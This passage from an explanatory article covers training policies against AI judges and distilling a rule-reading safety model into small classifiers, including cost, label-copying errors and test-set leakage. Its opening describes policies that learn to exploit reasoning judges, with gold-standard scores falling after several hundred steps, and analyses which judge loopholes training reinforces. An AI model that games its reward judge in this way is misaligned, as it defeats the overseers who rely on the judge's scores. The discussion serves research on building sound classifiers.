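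The experiment concerned quality rather than harm, so it doesn't show how often a harm classifier would fail this way, but it makes the reassuring result from Agnihotri and Kapoor less conclusive. Their policy didn't exploit its judge, but it trained for only 100 steps. The policies trained against reasoning judges improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold-standard scores rose sharply.

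*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a kind of bad answer only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so not every error in a judge affects training. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, but the policy gives the first once in a million attempts and the second once in a hundred. The second kind earns a reward about 1,100 times as often, although a test of the judge alone would make the first look worse. A safe starting policy therefore gives some protection, as long as it rarely produces the answers that the judge gets wrong.

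### Using a rule-reading model to train a small classifier

A team can avoid most of the cost by having a rule-reading model label a large set of examples and training a small classifier on the labels, as Google does for its ads. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, which takes a list of hazards in its prompt, to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets. One of the small classifiers trained on these labels needs about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, while models the size of Llama Guard 3 take seconds.

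The students did about as well as the teacher on adversarial prompts, but the teacher did better on a cleaner test set. One student wrongly flagged 3.8% of the 600 harmless prompts in the test, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, a difference of only about six prompts.

A student trained this way learns from the labels but not the rules, so it lacks its teacher's main advantage. When a rule changes, the team has to relabel the data and retrain the student. The teacher can relabel cheaply, and retraining on the whole collection each time avoids forgetting. If the team retrains only on recent traffic, the student can forget old harms, as any other classifier can.

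The student also needs violations to learn from, and a teacher can't label any that aren't in the data. Rebalancing the categories was the only decisive part of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' method, and even then self-harm had few examples. A team that took its examples from a safe policy's answers would have too few violations in every category.

Students copy their teachers' mistakes as well. *PCoreSet* (2025) analyses students that learn from a mixture of true labels and a teacher's predictions:

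$$f^*(x) = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,f(x).$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $f(x)$ is the teacher's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the true label. Suppose the teacher gives a real violation a probability of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the student's target is about 0.31, so it learns to classify the item as harmless. To bring the target above 0.5, $\lambda$ must be nearly 0.5. If nobody has labelled the item, the student's target is 0.02.

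da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected some of these mistakes by using datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where a "safe" label must be wrong. They also kept a separate test set that the teacher hadn't labelled. If the teacher had labelled the test set, a student that copied all its mistakes would have scored 100%.

*ErrOPD* (2026) studied distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's outputs. Rare errors sometimes reached the student late in training, and only in some runs, so a team that tests the student early could miss them.
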